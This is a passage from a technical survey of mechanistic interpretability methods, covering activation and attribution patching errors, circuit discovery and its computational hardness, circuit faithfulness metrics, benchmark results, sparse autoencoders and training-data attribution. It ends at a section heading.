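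Accuracy loses even more information. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on copying a repeated word sequence, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time, and on arithmetic, which it always got wrong. Removing a head can't lower the arithmetic accuracy below zero, but it still changes the log-probability of the right answer.

Huang also found a large disagreement with a simpler cause, an error in existing code. An attention layer in GPT-2 computes its heads' outputs separately, places them side by side and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, the code has to zero that head's slice before the mixing. The faulty version zeroed the same slice afterwards, which removes part of every head's output. Across all 144 heads, the effects computed by the correct and faulty versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their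 top five heads had none in common. Nobody has a use for the quantity the faulty version computes, so it isn't a rival notion of importance.

Readers can overinterpret even the correct version. On held-out copying prompts, removing one of the top five heads lowered log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. But removing these heads also lowered it by about 0.27 nats on arithmetic. The difference between the tasks was not statistically significant, and it shrank when Huang repeated the test with more prompts. Some of the effect could be general disruption, especially since zeroing a head creates a state that never occurred in training.

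The remaining choice is the direction of patching. The formula above uses *noising*, which puts an activation from x′ into a run on x. *Denoising* puts an activation from x into a run on x′, as in the IOI test. The two correspond to removal and addition in the OR example, so they can give completely different results for redundant components.

### A straight line through a curve

Attribution patching replaces the second run with a gradient. Write a for a component's activation, a + δ for the replacement, and M(a) for the output number as a function of that activation alone. The exact effect is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion treats M as a straight line with the slope it has at a:

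Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, compute the activations, and one backward pass computes the gradient for every component. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of each of the 2.7 billion activations in the Chinchilla example.

The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between a and a + δ. It clearly fails when M is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and the patch moves a from −4 to 4. The output rises by 0.964, from 0.018 to 0.982, but the gradient estimate is only 8 × 0.0177 = 0.14, because the curve is almost flat at −4, with a slope of 0.0177. Adding more terms of the Taylor series seems the natural remedy.

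| Method | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient only | 0.14 |
| Gradient and second-order term | 0.69 |
| Gradient, second-order and third-order terms | 2.03 |
| Second-order estimate in 5 equal steps | 0.98 |
| Second-order estimate in 10 equal steps | 0.968 |
| **Exact effect** | **0.964** |

The second-order term, half the second derivative times δ², adds 0.54 and recovers much of the effect that the gradient estimate missed. Adding the third-order term makes the estimate more than twice the true effect, because the Taylor series of a sigmoid around −4 converges only for steps shorter than about 5.1. Splitting the patch into short steps works better because the estimate then follows the sigmoid's curve.

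The gradient estimate also depends on the starting point. Moving a from 0 to 4 raises the sigmoid by 0.48, and moving it back lowers it by the same amount, but the gradient estimates are 1.00 for the increase and −0.07 for the decrease. So noising and denoising can produce estimates of very different sizes even when their exact effects have the same size.

The gradient estimate is therefore a proxy unless we can bound the curvature. The stepwise estimate is an approximation for any smooth M, because its error shrinks as the number of steps grows.

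### Two ways to miss a component

Kramár and colleagues rank all components by their effect as estimated from the gradient, then patch the top ones to measure their exact effects, starting with the largest. This exposes any component with a falsely high estimate. A falsely low estimate is a worse problem because the component may never be patched. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates.

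The first is *saturation*, as in the sigmoid example. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to score positions in the text, and a softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When one position already has nearly all the weight, small changes to a query or key barely change the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though replacing the whole query can still move the attention elsewhere. Recomputing the attention weights exactly for each replacement, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, fixes this. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

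The other cause is *cancellation*. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To reduce this problem, they recompute the gradient once for each layer with the paths through that layer blocked, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect. The estimate is 1.00 with that layer blocked, 0 with the component's own layer blocked, and 0.01 with any of the other ten blocked. These sum to 1.10, which is divided by 11 instead of 12 to allow for the zero, giving 0.10. This matches the component's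 true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible.

The improved method, AtP\*, combines both remedies. On Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any method that patched groups of components, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. The gradient worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated prompts. However, the experiments tested the rankings of components, not the sizes of the estimated effects. AtP\* also did notably worse at estimating denoising effects on IOI, which Kramár and colleagues cannot satisfactorily explain.

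They define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect over prompts, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of its effects. A component that raises the output by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others has an importance of 0 by the definition and 1 by the estimate. They chose this estimate to avoid missing components whose effects vary in sign, which are common.

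### A statistical limit on what was missed

After checking the top components, a researcher may want to know how large an effect could remain among the rest. Patching them all would defeat the purpose of the filter, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups instead:

1. Draw a random set of components, including each one with a small probability p, such as 0.01 or 0.03, and patch the whole set at once.
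2. Repeat many times. For each component, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it.
3. Choose a threshold θ and test, for each unchecked component, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ.
4. Find the smallest θ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every unchecked component.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ". Each random set provides information about every component, so the method takes far fewer runs than patching them one by one. It is especially efficient for a large collection of prompts, because each run can use a different prompt.

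The procedure assumes that effects are roughly additive and that the measured effects are close to normally distributed. If components interact in pairs, the expected estimate for component n differs from its true effect by p times the sum of its interactions with the other components. For example, if n has a true effect of 1, its interactions sum to −20, and p = 0.03, the expected estimate is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, however many samples are taken. The stated confidence accounts for sampling noise but not for this error.

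### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the gradient estimate into two parts:

Δ − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, so the first part is the second-order term from the sigmoid example. The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the curvature changes along the patch. Computing all of H would be impractical, but the first part needs only the product Hδ, which two backward passes give.

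Like the curvature bound for 1 − e^(−5x), this bound can be too loose to be useful. In the sigmoid example, it is 2.7 even with the smallest valid L₃ (about 0.032). For language models, Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by measuring curvature at three points along each patch, which can only underestimate it. The resulting bounds held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B, so they aren't guarantees.

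The *reliability score*, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate, can serve as a warning sign. A high score means that the estimate is suspect. In the sigmoid example, the score is 0.54/0.14 = 3.9. On 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. A low score doesn't guarantee accuracy either. For the sigmoid moving from 0 to 4, the second derivative at the start is 0, so the score is 0 even though the estimate is twice the true effect.

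### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the response of the network downstream of the patched component, not from the curvature of the component itself. For neurons, the second derivative of the final output was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

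The conclusion that the curvature lies downstream is sound for attention heads, because the patches replaced each head's output, which has no further nonlinearity. The evidence is weaker for neurons. If z is a neuron's input, f its activation function and M the output as a function of f(z), the chain rule gives the total curvature as M″·f′(z)² + M′·f″(z). If the downstream network were linear, M″ would be 0 and the total curvature would be M′·f″(z). Because the downstream slope M′ differs between neurons, the total could still correlate weakly with f″(z). A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the curvature lies downstream.

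However, they also found that in Pythia-410M, the gradient estimate of the effect of patching a neuron had a median error of 35% before the activation function and 4% after it. The exact effect is the same in both places, so most of the error for these neurons seems to come from their own activation function. Patching after the function avoids this error and has no drawback, and Kramár and colleagues had already adopted this practice.

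### How much the correction helps

Adding the second-order term reduced the median error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, depending on the model. The estimates improved much less for the heads with the largest effects. The table gives the average error for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The model's task is to complete a fact in the "factual" prompts and to give a plausible end year for a war in the "greater-than" prompts.

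| Model and task | Gradient only | Second-order | Second-order, 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53% | 51% | 49% |
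| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 61% | 57% | 57% |

For Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the patches were so large that a single second-order step made the estimate worse, as the third-order term did in the sigmoid example. On the factual tasks, none of the corrections helped much.

That failure is puzzling because integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should give the exact effect with enough steps, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But with 10 steps its error was 64% on Pythia's factual task, and on Pythia's IOI task the error stayed at about 18% when the steps increased from 10 to 35. Either the output changes so abruptly along the path that 35 steps are too few to capture it, or the estimates and the reference values differ in some other way, such as which activations get replaced. In the latter case, part of the reported error doesn't come from the gradient approximation.

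The correction can still matter for individual heads. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranks 7th on IOI, with a true effect of 0.77. Its gradient estimate of 0.17 put it 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 flagged it, and the second-order estimate of 0.40 moved it up to 12th.

Patching this head exactly would have given 0.77, and it takes only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for their correction, or ten for the five-step version. By that count, patching a flagged head exactly takes less computation than correcting its estimate.

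The correction saves computation only if one calculation serves many heads. An appendix describes computing a single Hessian-vector product for all of them together, but the result no longer estimates the effect of patching one head alone. Suppose the output is a₁a₂ and both activations move from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, because the other is still 0. The joint product adds half of the interaction to each component's estimate, so both get 1/2. This is the Shapley value, which is a reasonable quantity to want, and the joint estimate equals it whenever the output is a quadratic function of the activations.

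### Two robot models

Gradient estimates can also fail across a whole model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by using synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming absent objects, or deleting the text. Their output number was the error in the predicted movement. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations to estimate the effect of each attention layer in the part of the model that generates actions, then measured the exact effect of some layers by patching them.

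The estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reversed directions caused the most striking errors. For four layers of π0.5, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, which is still too low to be useful.

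Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses build up over the many layers that follow an early patch. The size of the patches may also contribute, since each one replaced the output of a whole attention layer. Kramár and colleagues warned that the gradient may be less reliable for such large components than for single heads or neurons. But neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two models, since both had the same kind of patch. The π0.5 estimates themselves gave no sign that they were wrong, so the exact measurements were needed to detect the error.

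### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

An exact measurement of one component also reveals the error of its gradient estimate, and other components may have similar errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use this in a method called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect from the gradient.
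2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate, and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error of this sample and add it to the estimate of every component that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

For instance, if the sampled estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the estimate for every unmeasured component goes up by the median, 0.03. The median is better than the mean because a few components have very large errors.

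The obvious alternative is to skip the sample and patch more of the components with large estimates. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time, which for Guided-AP meant 256 exact measurements per layer. Each layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's average error was. In the agreement task, the model must choose the verb form that matches the subject.

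| Model | IOI | Factual | Subject–verb agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The method helps when most errors on a prompt have the same sign and similar sizes, and when the shift helps more than the extra measurements it replaces would have. The sample must also be representative of the unmeasured components. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the shift increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

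A lower average error doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of neurons. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important ones, and adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order. The lower error is therefore of little help to someone who only wants a shortlist of important neurons. The time savings also vary by task. On IOI, patching by estimated size took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring Gemma's total error below 1% of the total effect, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. Patching by estimated size was faster on subject–verb agreement, and on the factual task Guided-AP only got the error down to 1.2%.

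A second version learns from earlier prompts. If a head's estimate is usually too low by about the same amount, a few measurements can correct the estimate of its average effect over thousands of new prompts without further patching. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in one of the two models tested (Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and by 79% in the other. Using the measurements to estimate the averages directly gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to learn the correction.

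On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same correction increased the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error. If a head's estimates are too low by 0.10 on average, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, while adding 0.25 leaves 0.15. The correction probably failed because the method had measured heads only on prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors on those prompts were not typical.

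Errors measured on earlier prompts can also help choose which heads to patch exactly on later ones. This requires only the size of each head's error, not its sign, but the results were mixed. With 16 exact measurements per prompt, this method's average error on IOI was 12% lower in Qwen3-8B and 29% higher in Qwen2.5-7B than that from patching the heads with the largest estimates. Where learning from earlier prompts helped, the projected computation saved matched that used for the initial measurements after 500 to 2,700 prompts for correcting averages and 1,900 to 24,000 for choosing heads. For an analysis with fewer prompts, it is better to use the computation to patch more heads exactly.

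## Finding the set of components that produces a behaviour

Measuring components one at a time, as activation patching does, doesn't establish which of them together produce a behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of components, or of connections between them, that researchers say does so. They test a circuit by overwriting everything outside it with replacement activations, usually from a contrasting prompt, while the circuit itself runs normally. Let m be a number read off the output, such as the logit difference. A common score for a circuit C is

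faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m(M) comes from the untouched model M and m(∅) from a run with everything replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's output on this measure. The whole model always scores 1, so the target is the smallest circuit whose score is close enough to 1.

### How hard the search is

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form roughly 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, including 487,344 sets of three and about 8 × 10¹⁴ sets of ten. Models have far more connections than heads. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B.

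Better search algorithms can't avoid the problem in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multi-layer perceptrons, the simple networks that also form part of every transformer. They call a set of neurons *sufficient* if it gives the network's output on its own. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, even checking it requires a search for an input on which it fails. That version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Restricting the problem to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty.

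Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't remove it either. Under standard conjectures, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or come as close as one likes in percentage terms. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally be wrong or slow. (Ruling out arbitrarily close answers is weaker than ruling out, say, a guarantee of at most twice the smallest size.)

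One relaxed version of the problem can be solved easily by deleting neurons one by one until none are left. Since the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, some deletion must break the behaviour. The neurons present just before that deletion form a sufficient circuit. Removing that one neuron breaks the circuit, but any number of the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit, and they suggest that practical search methods succeed mostly at finding circuits of this kind. Their hardness results concern the worst case, so the problem could be easier for trained networks, but they see no sign of that in the experiments so far.

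### Why accurate effects can give a poor circuit

Suppose components A and B can each supply 1 unit of output but together still supply only 1, and component C always adds 0.2. The full model then outputs 1.2.

| Circuit | Output | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.2 | 17% |
| A, or B | 1.0 | 83% |
| A and B | 1.0 | 83% |
| A and C, or B and C | 1.2 | 100% |

Removing A or B alone from the full model has no effect, and removing C lowers performance by 0.2. Ranking components by these exact effects puts C first, although it is the worst single component to keep. Averaging the gradient as all three components move together from 0 to 1 gives A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. These scores correctly rank the best single component first, but the top two are A and B, which together reach only 83% of the full model's performance. No ranking that treats A and B alike can identify both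 the best single component and the best pair.

Zhang and Wang note that patching several components together adds an interaction term for each pair, which scores for single components leave out. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and 79,000 connections form about 3 billion pairs. Groups of three or more components can also have interactions of their own.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), a method from 2023, accounts for some interactions by testing each connection with the earlier deletions still in force. It works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the output changes by less than a threshold. In the example, deleting A would not change the output, but then deleting B would change it by 1, so ACDC would keep B and C. If it tested B first, it would keep A and C. ACDC requires a run for every connection, so *Attribution Patching Outperforms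 Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) proposed *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which uses gradients to score all connections at once. A later variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the two prompts.

A circuit from which no component can be removed without losing the behaviour isn't always the smallest circuit that produces it. If component A alone can produce the behaviour, and so can B and D together, a search that tests A first deletes it, because B and D still produce the behaviour. The search then can't remove B or D, so it ends with a circuit twice as large as it needs to be.

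### Sufficient, necessary and complete

In the table's example, the circuit of A and C is sufficient, but A isn't necessary, because B can take its place. Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons necessary if it overlaps every sufficient circuit. Removing such a set always breaks the behaviour, even in a network with many backups, but finding a small one is also NP-hard. A narrower test is to check whether the behaviour survives the removal of any small group of components from a given list, which is practical if the list is short, however large the rest of the network is.

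"Interpretability in the Wild", which mapped GPT-2's circuit for the IOI task, also required *completeness*, meaning that removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model should have similar results. The circuit of A and C fails this test because it outputs 0.2 without A, while the full model without A still outputs 1.2.

Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that, under this test, deleting components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. For instance, suppose three components add 1, 1 and −1 to the output. The first component alone passes, because it outputs 1 like the full model, and removing it takes both outputs to 0. Adding the second component, which the model does use, makes the circuit fail, because it then outputs 2. They also found circuits that pass the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality but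 contain smaller circuits that pass them too.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits for preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality. Circuits built into a model by hand fitted the ideal, while those discovered in trained models fitted it to varying degrees.

### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares circuit-finding methods on the same models, prompts and tests. Its tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and the benchmark replaces activations outside each circuit with those from a contrasting prompt. It then computes two scores. The *performance ratio* is the area under the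 curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The *model distance* is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so a perfect match scores 0.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. The table gives performance ratios for the settings where exact patching of every connection was available for comparison.

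| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Isolating whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Ensemble of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

On Qwen-2.5, circuits built from exact single-connection effects scored lower than circuits built from EAP-IG's estimates. One possible reason, suggested by the example with A, B and C, is that EAP-IG changes the whole input at once and so gives redundant connections some credit, while exact patching gives them none.

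A performance ratio above 1 means that a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer. Explaining the model requires keeping those components, but leaving them out improves performance, so performance ratio and model distance reward different circuits. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a performance ratio of 3.20 and a model distance of 0.04. These figures can't describe the same circuits, because a ratio of 3.20 implies a distance of at least 2.20.

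The entry with the lowest model distances on several tasks used EAP-IG's scores but selected connections differently. It discarded connections whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the prompts, kept a fixed share of connections with positive effects, and replaced greedy selection with integer programming. Its distances on IOI were 0.01 to 0.04 across four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, however, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall.

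### One circuit, many scores

A circuit's score depends on how the researcher replaces the activations outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The paper also retested the IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in a test that replaced whole components with their average activations. When the researchers replaced individual connections instead, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activations from other prompts instead of averages, and also when they replaced activations at every position in the text rather than only at those the circuit left out.

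The connection-level result is awkward because the IOI circuit is a claim about particular connections, so testing connections matches the claim better than the original test did. Some of the other choices have no correct setting. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the correct circuit therefore depends on the replacement rule.

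The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, while averaging the two ratios gives 288%. The second prompt dominates the average of the ratios because the full model's logit difference on it is close to zero. The IOI circuit's scores on individual prompts included outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

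*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes such extremes mainly to this small denominator, not to defects in the circuits. That explains the outliers, but Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread in the middle half of the scores, so the circuits may still be defective on the remaining prompts.

### One model, many circuits

The search can also return different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. For EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

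Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation equal to the mean leaves a standard error of about 3% of the mean. A connection with a large effect should reliably be included, but one near the cut-off can easily be included in one sample and left out of another. To measure how much the circuit varies, Méloux and colleagues reran the search on 100 resampled data sets for each of three small models and three tasks. They compared circuits by *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

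| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits of 100 connections each have an index of 0.56, they share about 72 connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is at least 0.8. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, a task on which the circuits did badly. Oddly, resampling old prompts also changed the circuits more than drawing new prompts did.

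Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet one of these circuits had 10 connections, another had 28, and they shared only three. A faithfulness test would give no reason to prefer either one. On IOI, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about whether the search would be stable for circuits that work.

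EAP is deterministic once the prompts are fixed, so the random seed matters only through the choice of prompts and any noise used to corrupt them. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most when the noise amplitude was about 0.2.

Some of the instability comes from EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies a connection's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then add up the results. Suppose the output is a₁² + 0.8a₂, and as the input x moves from 0 to 1, a₁ = x² and a₂ = x. The true effects of a₁ and a₂ are 1 and 0.8. EAP-IG's formula gives 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses their order, while the new formula gives the true effects. Wu and colleagues prove that the new formula always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. They also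 tested it on four models and three tasks, comparing the circuits it found from different samples of 1,000 prompts. These circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and usually more, and were about as faithful.

A better formula can't help if the model uses different components for different wordings. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. A search that averages over templates can hide this split, and the resulting circuit would describe neither group well. Wu and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues as evidence that circuits change dramatically under paraphrasing, but the average overlap of 0.80 doesn't show this.

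Sun avoids the cut-off by comparing the ranking of all connections. He divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and scored Gemma-2-2B's connections separately for each group. The rankings fell into roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number formed a different family from those with a longer second number, and swapping the operands could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun infers that no two groups use identical circuits, but sampling noise alone would make every pair of rankings differ. The five families and the matching differences in accuracy are stronger evidence that the circuits differ. At a looser threshold all 64 groups merged into one family, which suggests they share some components.

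### Replacement models

Neurons and attention heads often take part in many unrelated computations, so a circuit made of them is hard to interpret even if it is correct. Researchers therefore build substitutes whose parts are easier to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns to turn an activation vector into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the vector from that list. A *transcoder* learns to predict a layer's output from its input using a similar list. A *replacement model* uses such substitutes in place of the original parts, and researchers can search for circuits among its features.

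The usual check is *reconstruction error*, the average squared distance, over typical data, between the original activation vector and the rebuilt or predicted one. This error can be low even when the substitute loses the behaviour entirely. Suppose an activation has two parts with variances of 100 and 1, and the model's answer depends only on the second. A substitute that keeps only the first part misses about 1% of the variance but loses everything that determines the answer.

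Even zero error doesn't show that the substitute computes its result in the same way as the original model. If a layer outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, a transcoder that outputs x₂ makes no errors, but a circuit traced through it would wrongly attribute the output to x₂. To detect the mistake, a researcher has to change only x₂ in the original model and observe that the layer's output stays the same. Perfect reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. For example, a and b can be calculated exactly from a + b and a − b, so either pair gives zero error. By the definitions used here, reconstruction error is therefore a proxy for similarity of mechanism.

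MIB tests interventions on the original models. For example, a researcher selects features that supposedly encode the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. She replaces their values with those from a prompt whose answer is in another position, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the original model continue. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's output changes as expected. The table, from Arad and colleagues, compares features selected from individual neurons and from SAEs. The last column shows distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions in activation space from examples of the desired change. The figures are averages over layers.

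| Variable and model | Neurons | SAE features | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | 63% | 51% | 77% |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | 66% | 58% | 77% |
| Answer token, Gemma-2 2B | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Answer token, Llama-3.1 8B | 86% | 80% | 94% |
| A city's country, Gemma-2 2B | 53% | 49% | 57% |
| A city's country, Llama-3.1 8B | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| Carried digit in addition, Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 32% | 31% |
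| Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 47% | 38% | 54% |

Neurons scored higher than SAE features in all eight rows and in the four other comparisons that included both. At the best layer, though, SAE features were ahead by one point in a few cases. The SAEs had no advantage in isolating these variables, but they may isolate other variables in a model better than neurons do.

A high score on this check isn't conclusive either. One team in the competition added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the score for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 8B from 75% to 83% or 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods could find any variable, including one the model doesn't have, and call for further controls.

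Circuits made of SAE features also need testing against the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that such circuits for temporarily ambiguous sentences had faithfulness scores far above or far below 1 in Pythia-70M, with one at 3.48. Two circuits in Gemma scored 0.23 and 0.07. Adding features moved faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and with reversals. Gradient estimates may also be less accurate for these features because, as Zhang and Wang note, the SAE's activation function adds curvature.

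*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the fidelity of proxies as an open problem and instability across random seeds as a failing of SAEs. Another approach is to train the model itself to be sparse, so that no substitute is needed. Wu and colleagues tested whether this would make a model use a single circuit for every sentence template, and found no strong evidence that it did.

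## The effect of a training example on a trained model

A model's components get their settings from training data, so an output can also be attributed to training examples. Approximations usually target *leave-one-out retraining*, in which a researcher trains one model on all the data and another without one example, then compares the two. The comparison is usually of their loss (a measure of how bad a prediction is) on a chosen test input, called the *query*. Scoring every image in a set of 50,000 this way takes 50,000 extra training runs.

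Two training runs on the same data give different models, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Retraining without an example therefore doesn't give a single exact value for that example's effect. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, and removing an example raises the average loss by 0.001. Measuring this effect with a standard error of half its size takes 80,000 runs with the example and another 80,000 without it.

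The target could be the change in the average output over training runs when an example is removed, or the change in one run's output with its random choices held fixed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose a broader target, the change in the whole distribution of outputs. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. If a model's behaviour affects which data it is trained on next, removing an example also changes the later data, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) includes that change in the target.

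### The influence function

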